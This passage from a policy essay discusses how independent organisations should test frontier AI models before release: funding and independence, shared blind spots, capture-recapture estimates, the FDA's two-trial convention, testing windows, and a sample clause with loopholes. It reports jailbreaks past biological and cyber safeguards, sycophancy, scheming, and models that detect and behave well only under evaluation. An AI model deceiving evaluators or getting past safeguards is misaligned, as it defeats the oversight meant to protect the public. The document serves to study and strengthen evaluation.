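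A pooled fund breaks the link between one company's payment and one tester's income, but the industry still has influence if the same companies appoint the managers or can stop contributing after a bad year. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the initial money. That would start the fund quickly, but companies would find it harder to use a compulsory levy as leverage.

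A regulator could also assign the testers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would keep a list of qualified organisations for each kind of risk and choose partly at random among those with staff available. If three organisations could test for biological risks, each would expect about a third of the work however harsh its reports were. The regulator would need to set a fee that covered the whole test. In Gujarat the new fee was nearly twice the old average, because plants had been paying too little to cover proper measurements.

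Assigning testers purely at random would waste time, because one team may already have the right tests while another may need months to build them. The regulator could first match testers to risks, then draw lots only among the teams able to do the work. Developers could object for specific reasons, such as poor security or ties to a rival, but the regulator would decide.

Governments already pay some testing organisations directly. SecureBio won an award from CAISI and later joined a group led by the testing organisation FAR.AI on a contract to help the European Commission assess biological and other risks. SecureBio says its part will last three years. A long public contract lets an organisation hire specialists without asking developers for money, but it also makes the organisation dependent on the government. METR, for example, receives funding from UK AISI, so a rule that counted the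 two as separate organisations should at least require them to disclose that funding.

Testers also need supervision. Ee and colleagues suggest that a separate authority, such as an audit oversight board, set standards on conflicts of interest and check that testers follow them. The United States created a similar body for company auditors after the Enron scandal. It decides which auditors may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine those auditors. A board for AI testers could keep the list of organisations that a regulator assigns to tests, and remove any that hide conflicts.

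### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

The main objection to independence requirements is that few people can do the work, and most of them know one another. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise have probably encountered those they assess. A rule that barred everyone who had ever worked at a frontier developer could easily leave too few testers.

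In Gujarat, the same audit firms became more honest when the researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. This suggests that regulators can be strict about money and control without banning everyone who has worked in the industry. Testers can understand biology or cybersecurity without having a share in the developer, a consulting contract with it or a fee that depends on the result.

Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to address because a central fund cannot remove them, but regulators can rely on narrower limits. A person who recently left one developer can still test another company's model if they hold no shares in either and disclose the connection. Someone with rare expertise could advise on how to design a test while colleagues without ties run it and judge the results. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to check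 an important decision.

Some exclusions would still reduce the supply of testers. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. Many of them would need training and secure facilities first. Until more testers are available, a regulator could accept an organisation with a minor conflict of interest if no better-placed one exists and the published report names the conflict. It should not extend this exception to organisations owned by the developer or paid according to their findings.

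## What a second organisation adds

A second organisation might find serious failures that the first missed, even if the first was fully independent. The overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many failures remain undiscovered. Requiring two organisations makes it harder for a developer to rely on one lenient tester. All three benefits shrink if the two organisations work in the same way, and the first two largely disappear if they test different risks.

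### Shared blind spots

Suppose two organisations each have a 60% chance of finding a particular failure. If the chances are independent, there is a 16% chance that both miss it (0.4 × 0.4), so at least one finds it 84% of the time, 24 percentage points more than with one organisation.

Independence here means that one organisation is no more or less likely to miss a failure when the other has missed it. That is unlikely in a small field where testers read the same papers and try the same public jailbreaks. Suppose neither organisation would think to look for a quarter of the serious failures, and each independently finds 80% of the rest. Each then finds 60% of the total. Together they find 96% of the failures they would look for, which is 72% of the total. If all their misses were independent, they would find 84% together. The failures that neither looks for therefore halve the gain from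 adding a second organisation, from 24 percentage points to 12.

The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. This method is most valuable if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

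Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to count as complete. The researchers then ran all 27 versions through a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

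Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 gave correct answers in more than 99.9% of tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed. If each version had failed just as often but independently of the others, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. One version from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

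Many of the shared faults were subtle. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong when a computer rounds numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove one person's slips more easily than misconceptions that several people share.

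The same could happen with AI models. By the time outside testers arrive, the developer has usually fixed the failures that are easy to find. Two organisations may then both report a clean result because they missed the same hard-to-find failure.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also doubted the independence assumption, arguing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify it for software that must almost never fail.

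A second version was still useful, because only one version failed in about 92% of the tests where any did. Knight and Leveson concluded that designers should not rely on chance to make versions different, and pointed out that hardware engineers deliberately change their designs to avoid shared failures. A regulator could similarly choose organisations with different methods. One might attack a model by hand while the other fine-tunes it or searches with automated tools.

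### Estimating how many failures remain

When two organisations search for the same kinds of failure, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many such failures exist. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish.

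Suppose organisation A finds 12 failures in a model and organisation B finds 10, with four on both lists. B found four of A's 12, or one third. If B's 10 are also about a third of all the failures, there are about 30 in total. The general formula is A's total times B's total, divided by the number they share, which here gives 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different failures, so about 12 remain unseen.

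A single organisation could not make this estimate. It would report 12 failures, the developer would fix them, and readers might think the model was nearly free of faults.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If the lists shared three failures instead of four, the estimate would rise to 40, with 21 unseen. If they shared five, it would fall to 24, with seven unseen. A regulator could use the estimate to distinguish a model with a few unseen failures from one with dozens, but not to set a precise limit.

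Shared methods make the estimate too low. Suppose both organisations start with the same collection of jailbreaks and therefore find eight failures in common instead of four. The formula then gives 15 failures in total. Together they have found 14, so only one appears to remain, even if the model has 30. The large overlap comes partly from searching in the same places, so it does not prove that the search was thorough. Failures that neither method can reach do not affect the overlap, so the formula cannot count them.

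Other arrangements make the estimate too high. If A and B divide the work, they will share few findings however thorough they are, and if they share none, the estimate cannot be calculated. The same thing happens if the developer fixes A's discoveries before B starts. The organisations therefore need to test the same version, keep their findings from each other until both have finished, and then agree on which findings describe the same failure. Matching failures is harder than recognising marked fish, because two jailbreaks that both use fiction to get past a refusal could count as one failure or two, and the choice changes the estimate.

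### One risk or several

Two organisations that test the same risk can check each other, while two that divide the risks cover more ground.

The Future of Life Institute lists what each of GPT-5's nine outside testers examined.

| Subject | Outside testers of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Biological capabilities | SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Jailbreaks and safeguards for biological risks | Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI |
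| Cyberattack capabilities | Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Automated AI research, uncontrolled replication and sabotage | METR |
| Covert and deceptive actions | Apollo Research |
| Frontier, content and psychosocial harms | Microsoft's AI Red Team |

Most of the nine had a distinct speciality. Biology and cyberattacks each had several testers, including two government institutes, so one organisation had a fair chance of catching what another missed. Only METR tested automated AI research and uncontrolled replication. If it overlooked a failure in either, the other eight probably would not have found it. Deception and sabotage are related, so Apollo and METR may have overlapped a little.

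By contrast, the two outside testers the institute names for Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo, both looked for misalignment, including whether the model detected that it was being evaluated. UK AISI also changed features of its test environments to see which affected the model's behaviour. Both gave Anthropic summaries of their early findings, which the company tried to reproduce. This is close to what a rule requiring two testers per risk would produce, but the institute mentions no outside test for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

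Even on misalignment, the two organisations shared a weakness, since a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass both sets of tests. UK AISI worked with an early snapshot. If Apollo had a later one, a difference between their results could come from the model rather than the testers.

Requiring two organisations per model would treat these releases alike, and requiring two per risk would strain the short supply of testers. A reasonable compromise is to require one organisation for each serious risk, and a second only where the model is close to a danger threshold or the developer's safety case relies heavily on a clean result.

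Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia when one auditor lacks the necessary range of skills. A consortium can cover several risks under one contract, which saves the developer some negotiation. But if its members plan their tests together and write one report, a regulator should count them as one organisation, because they no longer check each other's work independently.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

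In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models for the tests, and they published the results on 27 August. The exercise is a rare case of a second experienced team examining models that the first already knew well, though it took place after release and neither company would count as an independent tester of its rival.

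*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which a version of Claude held thousands of long simulated conversations with four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough to get detailed advice on bombs, spyware and terrorist attacks. The reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests. No model was egregiously misaligned, but all except o3, including Anthropic's own, struggled to some degree with sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them too readily).

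OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly outperforming o3. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less and made more errors. In tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

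OpenAI already knew some of what Anthropic's tests found. It says the weaknesses generally matched its own research priorities, and it welcomed the confirmation that its reasoning models were robust. But some tests covered subjects outside its usual priorities, such as whether a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test. The exercise supports that claim, though it does not measure how many additional failures a second team finds.

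It also shows how a team's tests can depend on its own models. One of OpenAI's tests reused conversations that its red-teamers had developed by attacking particular models, and OpenAI warns that these conversations may miss weaknesses in other models. Grading can also introduce errors. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Two organisations that use the same model to grade transcripts would share its mistakes, even if they wrote all their tests separately.

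### Two trials for a new drug

The most familiar precedent for requiring two tests comes from medicine. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that their products work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally took this to mean at least two well-controlled studies, "each convincing on its own". The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) gives the reasons.

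One reason is that a useless drug can look effective by chance. At the usual statistical threshold, this happens in about one trial in 40. If a company needs two successful trials, a useless drug will pass both about one time in 1,600. A single trial may also have an undetected bias, depend on conditions at one hospital or, rarely, be fraudulent.

A two-organisation rule for AI follows similar logic, because a dangerous model would have to get past both testers. The numbers are much less impressive, however. In the earlier example, adding a second organisation cut the chance of missing a failure from 40% to 16%, and only if the two were independent. Two trials recruit different patients, so bad luck in one does not make bad luck in the other more likely. But if one organisation misses a failure because nobody in the field has thought of it, the second may well miss it too.

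The FDA warned that an exact repeat of a trial can repeat the biases in its design, and that a study with a different design may be at least as convincing. Using different designs is a better model for AI testing than the FDA's requirement for two drug studies. That requirement also allowed one company to sponsor both studies, so it is weaker support for requiring two separate organisations.

The convention has since weakened. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial could be enough if other evidence supported it. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that, among new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, the most common number of supporting studies was one from 2017 onward.

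In February 2026 two FDA leaders, Prasad and Makary, announced that one trial, with confirmatory evidence, would become the default for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they argue that scientists now understand much better how drugs work, so a second trial is only one of many ways to make a result credible. They add that two badly designed trials can give false assurance. A major trial can also cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

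The change is less settled than the announcement suggested. Both men have left the agency. In June the FDA published a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which explains how companies can rely on one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from two trials, the old default, to one, which had been the exception. But according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance*, the draft is not binding and does not explicitly make one trial the default.

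The argument for one trial applies only partly to AI. Prasad and Makary would still consider requiring a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear, when the first trial measures a stand-in for the real outcome, or when it has some flaw. Tests of frontier models often have all three problems. Nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does, simulations stand in for real use, and the model may detect that it is being tested. A second testing organisation can work at the same time as the first, so it need not delay a release as a second drug trial might.

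Their warning about quality does apply, because two rushed tests that use public benchmarks could reassure people more than one would while adding very little evidence.

### Choosing a lenient tester

Developers usually choose their own testers, so a developer that wants to launch without controversy can choose an organisation that rarely finds much. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. There is little direct evidence that frontier developers do this, but the pollution audits in Gujarat show what can happen when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

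Suppose five organisations are qualified to test a model, and their chances of finding and reporting a particular serious failure are 90%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%. Assume that the organisations miss failures independently and that the developer knows which are the most lenient.

| Who chooses | Chance that the failure goes unreported |
|---|---|
| Developer chooses one | 70% |
| Regulator chooses one at random | 40% |
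| Developer chooses two | 35% |
| Developer chooses one, regulator chooses another at random | 23% |
| Regulator chooses two at random | 15% |

Requiring two organisations halves the risk when the developer chooses them, because the developer has to add a slightly stricter organisation to the most lenient one. But choosing a single organisation at random reduces the risk almost as much. If testers are scarce, a regulator may therefore gain nearly as much by taking over the choice as by requiring a second organisation. Letting the developer and the regulator choose one organisation each works better than either option, and it would let the developer keep a tester that already knows its systems.

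A second organisation may also make the first more careful. When only one team tests a model, nobody can easily tell whether it left out an awkward finding. If another team publishes that finding, the first will have to explain why it missed the problem or called it minor. This works only if both teams test for the same risk and the developer cannot block either report.

Developers could get round a two-organisation rule by inviting four organisations and presenting the two mildest reports. The FDA faced the same problem with drug trials, and its 1998 guidance says that one favourable study among several similar failures is not persuasive unless there is a strong reason to discount the failures. An AI rule could require developers to name every organisation that had access to the model before release, including any that stopped early or declined to reach a conclusion.

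### A second organisation or more time

A regulator could instead spend the same money on giving one organisation twice as long. If that organisation finds failures at a steady rate and has no blind spots, doubling its productive time raises its chance of finding a given failure from 60% to 84%, the same increase as adding an independent second organisation. The choice depends on how much time preparation takes and how different the organisations are.

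The next table assumes that each organisation spends its first ten working days on setup and elicitation, and the rest searching for failures. One organisation working for 40 days therefore spends 30 days searching, while two organisations working for 20 days each spend only 20 days searching in total. The last column also assumes that each organisation cannot find a quarter of serious failures.

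| Arrangement | Chance of finding a failure, no blind spots | Chance with blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, 20 days | 60% | 60% |
| One organisation, 40 days | 94% | 74% |
| Two organisations, 20 days each, same blind spots | 84% | 72% |
| Two organisations, 20 days each, unrelated blind spots | 84% | 84% |

Adding a second organisation is better than giving the first more time if the second can find problems the first never would. If both would miss the same problems, the second does no better than extra time, although the two can finish sooner by working in parallel. If the first can eventually find almost everything, extra time is better because only one organisation has to prepare.

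The advantage of more time over a second organisation is even greater when tests are very short. In a 12-day window, each organisation has only two days to search after 10 days of preparation. Adding a second organisation raises the total to four days of searching, while doubling the window gives the first organisation 14. Apollo had only a few days to test Claude Opus 4.6 and could not reach a conclusion, and a second organisation with the same few days would probably not have reached one either.

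The first organisation's record can help a regulator decide whether to give it more time or add a second organisation. If the first was still finding new serious failures at a steady rate in its last week, or its scores were still rising with more computing power, it should continue. If it has found nothing new for a week but has tried only one family of methods, a second organisation with different methods is likely to be more useful. A second organisation is also more useful when the developer chose the first, or when the release decision depends on a claim that few failures remain, because extra time does not let one team compare its findings with another's.

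## How a four-week minimum would be counted and enforced

A regulator has to decide which days count before it can require 20 business days of testing from two organisations. METR's test of GPT-5 would meet a four-week minimum under one way of counting but not another.

### The GPT-5 calendar

METR received its first snapshot of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, according to miclchen. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, the same day as its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives the length of METR's work as three weeks.

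| Period | Business days, counting both the first and the last | Leaving out the last day |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first access to release, 10 July to 7 August | 21 | 20 |
| METR's first access to interim report, 10 July to 1 August | 17 | 16 |
| Date of SecureBio's version without refusals to release, 26 July to 7 August | 9 | 8 |

METR had exactly the proposed minimum of 20 working days between access and release, if the day of release is not counted, and at most 17 between access and the interim report. miclchen adds that public information does not show whether METR could still use the model in the final week, so even the 20 days are uncertain. Monday 21 July was a public holiday in Belgium, so a regulator using the Brussels calendar would count 19 days instead of 20.

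Unless sources say whether they mean calendar or business days, accurate figures can also seem to conflict. OpenAI gave the length of the o3 test as 15 days and METR gave it as three weeks. Both may be right, since three working weeks contain 15 business days.

SecureBio tested an ordinary version of GPT-5 dated 13 July and a version without refusals dated 26 July. Even if OpenAI delivered each one immediately, SecureBio had at most 18 business days with the first before release day and eight with the second. Counting from the ordinary version would have included ten business days in which SecureBio could not properly measure the model's capabilities.

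### Starting and stopping the clock

The four weeks should start when a testing organisation has completed a trial run on every version it needs, because access may not work when the organisation signs the contract or receives a password. This also gives the developer a reason to fix faults quickly, since a late start delays its release.

METR's log of its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how many problems can arise after testing starts. METR received an early snapshot on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November, but learned only on 11 November that OpenAI considered the second one final. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The main results in the published report date from after the bug notice.

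METR had nine business days from first access to its preliminary report, counting both the first and last days, and three from the bug notice to the report. The model answered requests throughout, so a rule that stopped the clock only during outages would have counted all nine days.

A regulator could distinguish between faults that only delay testing and faults that make earlier results unreliable. An outage should pause the count until access returns, because the earlier results still hold. A fault of the second kind should restart the count. If a window of 20 business days had begun on 4 November, it would have ended on 1 December, ignoring public holidays. Restarting it on 12 November would have moved the end to 9 December, six business days later. That is a modest delay for a valid test, and the developer could avoid it by checking the snapshot before handing it over.

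Faults on the tester's side are harder to treat fairly. If they stopped the clock without limit, a badly organised tester could delay a release indefinitely. The regulator could allow a few extra days for these faults and extend the wait further only for faults on the developer's side. A safety halt, such as Anthropic's in July 2026, should stop the clock whoever caused it.

Testers also need the developer to answer questions. On 5 November METR sent OpenAI a checklist asking, for example, whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning, and it received the most important answers on 10 November. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says a similar checklist raised its confidence in the GPT-5 results, but METR did not independently verify OpenAI's answers about the later model. Since testers can begin technical work without the answers, giving the developer a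 deadline of about five business days makes more sense than holding the four-week count until the answers arrive.

### Minimum staff and computing

A rule that counts only days could be met by one part-time tester as easily as by a team of ten. For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks over ten days. They worked about 380 hours in total, an average of two hours a day each. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use for biological weapons, and says one of its filters would have blocked all three.

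That is an average of one report useful in practice for every 127 hours of work. With that average, the earlier formula for breaking a safeguard gives the chance of at least one such report.

| Work | Hours | Chance of at least one such report |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's test of GPT-5, over one week | 80 | 47% |
| One full-time tester, 20 days | 160 | 72% |
| Two full-time testers, 20 days | 320 | 92% |

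These figures come from one campaign against one model, and OpenAI decided which reports counted. But they suggest that a minimum of 320 expert hours per organisation would be a reasonable starting point, and that a single tester could easily miss something even in four full weeks.

A fixed amount of computing would go out of date faster. METR reviewed 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its two main sets of tasks and allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used. At that limit, 385 runs would need about 12.3 billion tokens. Gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt were modest, so a limit of 5 million, or about 1.9 billion in total, would have given similar results. A regulator that made 1.9 billion tokens the minimum in 2025 would have set it too low for 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest simulation used 73.1 million tokens.

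It would be better to require enough computing for the tester to run its planned tests twice, in case a snapshot is spoiled, as METR's was. The developer should also provide access fast enough for the tester to finish on time, because a large total allowance is of little use if the tester cannot use it before the testing period ends. Apollo Research, for example, could read GPT-5's internal reasoning only at a limited rate.

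### Whether the two organisations can share the time

"Four weeks of testing by two organisations" could mean four weeks each or two weeks each. Under the second reading, if each organisation needs ten working days for setup and elicitation, neither would have time left to search for failures. Each organisation should get the full 20 working days.

Two external red teams can work at the same time. Working one after the other would take 40 business days, or eight weeks, and the developer would probably change the model in between. Parallel work also lets the teams compare independent findings on the same version.

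The drawback is that the developer has to support two teams at once, often during its busiest weeks. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company appoint one person to coordinate the assessment, as companies in other industries do. If one organisation starts a week late, the release should wait until that organisation has had its full four weeks. Otherwise the developer could give the second organisation access on the last Friday and still claim that testing had lasted four weeks.

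### When the model changes

Developers keep improving a model while outsiders test it. If every change restarted the 20-day count, a developer would avoid strengthening a safeguard in the last week, but if no change did, it could release a different model from the one outsiders tested.

Requiring a retest after a large gain in capability would be circular, because nobody can measure the gain without testing the new version. METR noticed a similar circularity when it tried to define an "incremental" improvement by the resulting capabilities. It now thinks such definitions should ideally use inputs, such as elapsed time or added computing power. A retest rule could likewise depend on what the developer did to the model.

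| Change after testing begins | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| New price or screen design; same model, tools and safeguards | No retest |
| Stronger safeguard | Repeat the attacks that worked before and try new ones |
| More computing per answer, or new standing instructions | Rerun a sample of capability and safeguard tests |
| Further training, new tools or a weaker safeguard | Rerun a sample; restart the 20 days if the results differ materially |

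The table should include increases in computing per answer, even when the model stays the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with extra computing in parallel. It tests Pro separately when it judges that the extra computing could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This policy is sensible, but under a binding rule the testers should have a say in that judgement.

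With a small sample, testers can detect only large changes. Suppose the tested version completes a dangerous task in half its runs. Testers would need about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 400 to detect a rise to 60%. In a few days, they might manage 90 runs of each version on short tasks, but 400 could take as long as the original test.

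The regulator also needs proof that the released model is the one that outsiders tested. The developer could record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files, for each snapshot and for the final version. Matching hashes would show that the files were identical, but because even a tiny edit changes the hash, a mismatch would not show how much had changed. Filters and tools outside those files would need their own records.

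### Repairs and the release decision

OpenAI had three full business days between METR's interim report on GPT-5 and the launch. METR considered the risks it studied unlikely, so the short interval mattered little. But two outside groups spent two weeks attacking GPT-5's connections to other services and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI fixed some of the problems before release and planned to fix others later. UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of the biological safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

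Finding a flaw can take much less time than confirming the repair. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A configuration fault then kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's final version. The institute needed a working copy of the repaired system and some days to attack it, rather than a longer search for flaws.

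A rule could reserve five business days for repairs after the main window whenever testers report a serious flaw. For METR's test of GPT-5, counting 10 July as the first day, the 20-business-day window would have ended on 6 August and the repair period on 13 August. OpenAI could have released the model on 14 August, one week later than it did.

The regulator must also decide what happens if the repair fails. Under a rule that guarantees only time, the developer could release the model on day 21 whatever the testers found. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European code, is slightly stricter. Under it, outside assessment "may inform decisions", and the developer goes ahead only if it considers the risk acceptable. For a model that could, for instance, more than double the speed of AI researchers, the template recommends that an outside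 organisation and a governance board both approve the safety case before the company even uses the model internally.

A public authority is better placed than individual testers to decide whether a model can be released. If every tester had a veto, a mistaken one could block a safe model, and one that feared a lawsuit might describe a serious flaw as minor. An unresolved serious finding could hold back the release until the testers confirm a repair or the regulator rules on the dispute, which it might have to do within about ten business days. To limit arguments over what is serious, the regulator could use the danger thresholds in the developer's published framework.

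Holding back a release does little about dangers from the company's own use of the model or from its theft. METR noted that if it had found such a danger in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed when it received the model.

### Checking that the test took place

Publishing the terms of each test is the easiest check. System cards already include some of this information, but unevenly. The GPT-5 system card gives hours and weeks for FAR.AI, only "several weeks" for Microsoft, and no duration for Apollo. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol lists what it received but not for how long. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a much better example because it records both the nine days and the spoiled snapshot.

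A signed statement from the tester would give the regulator a second account of the testing. If the tester and the developer separately reported the dates, versions, hours and computing budget, the regulator could investigate any differences. The statement would be less reliable if the developer could edit it. METR redacted part of the context around its interim report on GPT-5, for example, though Sato says no redaction affected its conclusions. Dates and hours reveal few trade secrets, so a rule could exempt them from confidentiality agreements. Even then, a tester that hopes to be invited back may not mention that access was poor.

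An inspector can examine records that neither side publishes, such as server logs showing when the first request succeeded, which version handled it and how often the system failed. Inspections require skilled staff, so a regulator might inspect a random sample of releases, plus every release for which the two statements conflict. If a government institute was one of the two testers, another office should do the inspection.

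In Europe, the natural inspector is the AI Office, which can already request evaluation records. Signatories of the code must also update their model documentation when material changes occur and keep it for at least ten years after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In the United States, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Under such a law, officials could check a company's claim of four weeks of outside testing.

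If an inspector discovers after the launch that a tester had 12 working days instead of 20, giving the tester the other eight days would provide some of the missing information, but not the protection of testing before launch. The penalty would have to exceed what the developer gained by launching early, or a rich company might just pay it.

### A sample clause and how to evade it

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any law or proposal.

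1. Before a developer gives anyone outside the company access to a new frontier model, except for testing, two independent organisations must each have 20 business days of working access. The two periods may overlap.
2. Working access begins when the organisation completes a trial run on versions with and without safeguards. Outages stop the clock. Faults that invalidate earlier results restart it.
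3. Each organisation must spend at least 320 expert hours on the test. The developer must supply enough computing to run the planned tests twice and answer written questions within five business days.
4. If the developer trains the model further, adds tools or weakens a safeguard, the organisations must rerun a sample of tests. If the results differ materially, the 20 days begin again.
5. If either organisation reports a serious flaw, the developer must allow five business days for testing the repair. It may not release the model with the flaw unresolved unless the regulator permits it.
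6. The developer and each organisation must separately publish the dates, versions, hours, computing budget and interruptions.

A developer could comply with all six paragraphs and learn almost nothing. Suppose its new model is most dangerous in biology, but the developer hires two independent firms that specialise in website security and offensive content. Both get the required versions for 20 days, but neither can read the model's reasoning, because the clause does not mention it. The developer answers each question on the fifth day, with a single sentence. The firms have planned only public benchmarks, which they can run twice on a small computing budget. Their staff spend the remaining hours on familiar jailbreaks and report no serious flaw, so the repair period never begins. The published terms show 40 days of access and 640 expert hours.

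The regulator could close these gaps one at a time by requiring expertise in the model's main risks and access to its reasoning. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that increased access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. But each new requirement needs its own definition, and a developer's lawyers can look for the next gap.

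A seventh paragraph might do more than a longer list. It would require each organisation to publish what it requested but did not receive, and to declare whether its access was good enough to support a conclusion. If an organisation declared its access inadequate, the window would stay open until the developer supplied what was missing or persuaded the regulator that the request was unreasonable. This would make it harder for developers to treat day 20 as an automatic stopping point. Testers would be more willing to declare their access inadequate if the regulator, rather than the developer, chose who ran the next test.
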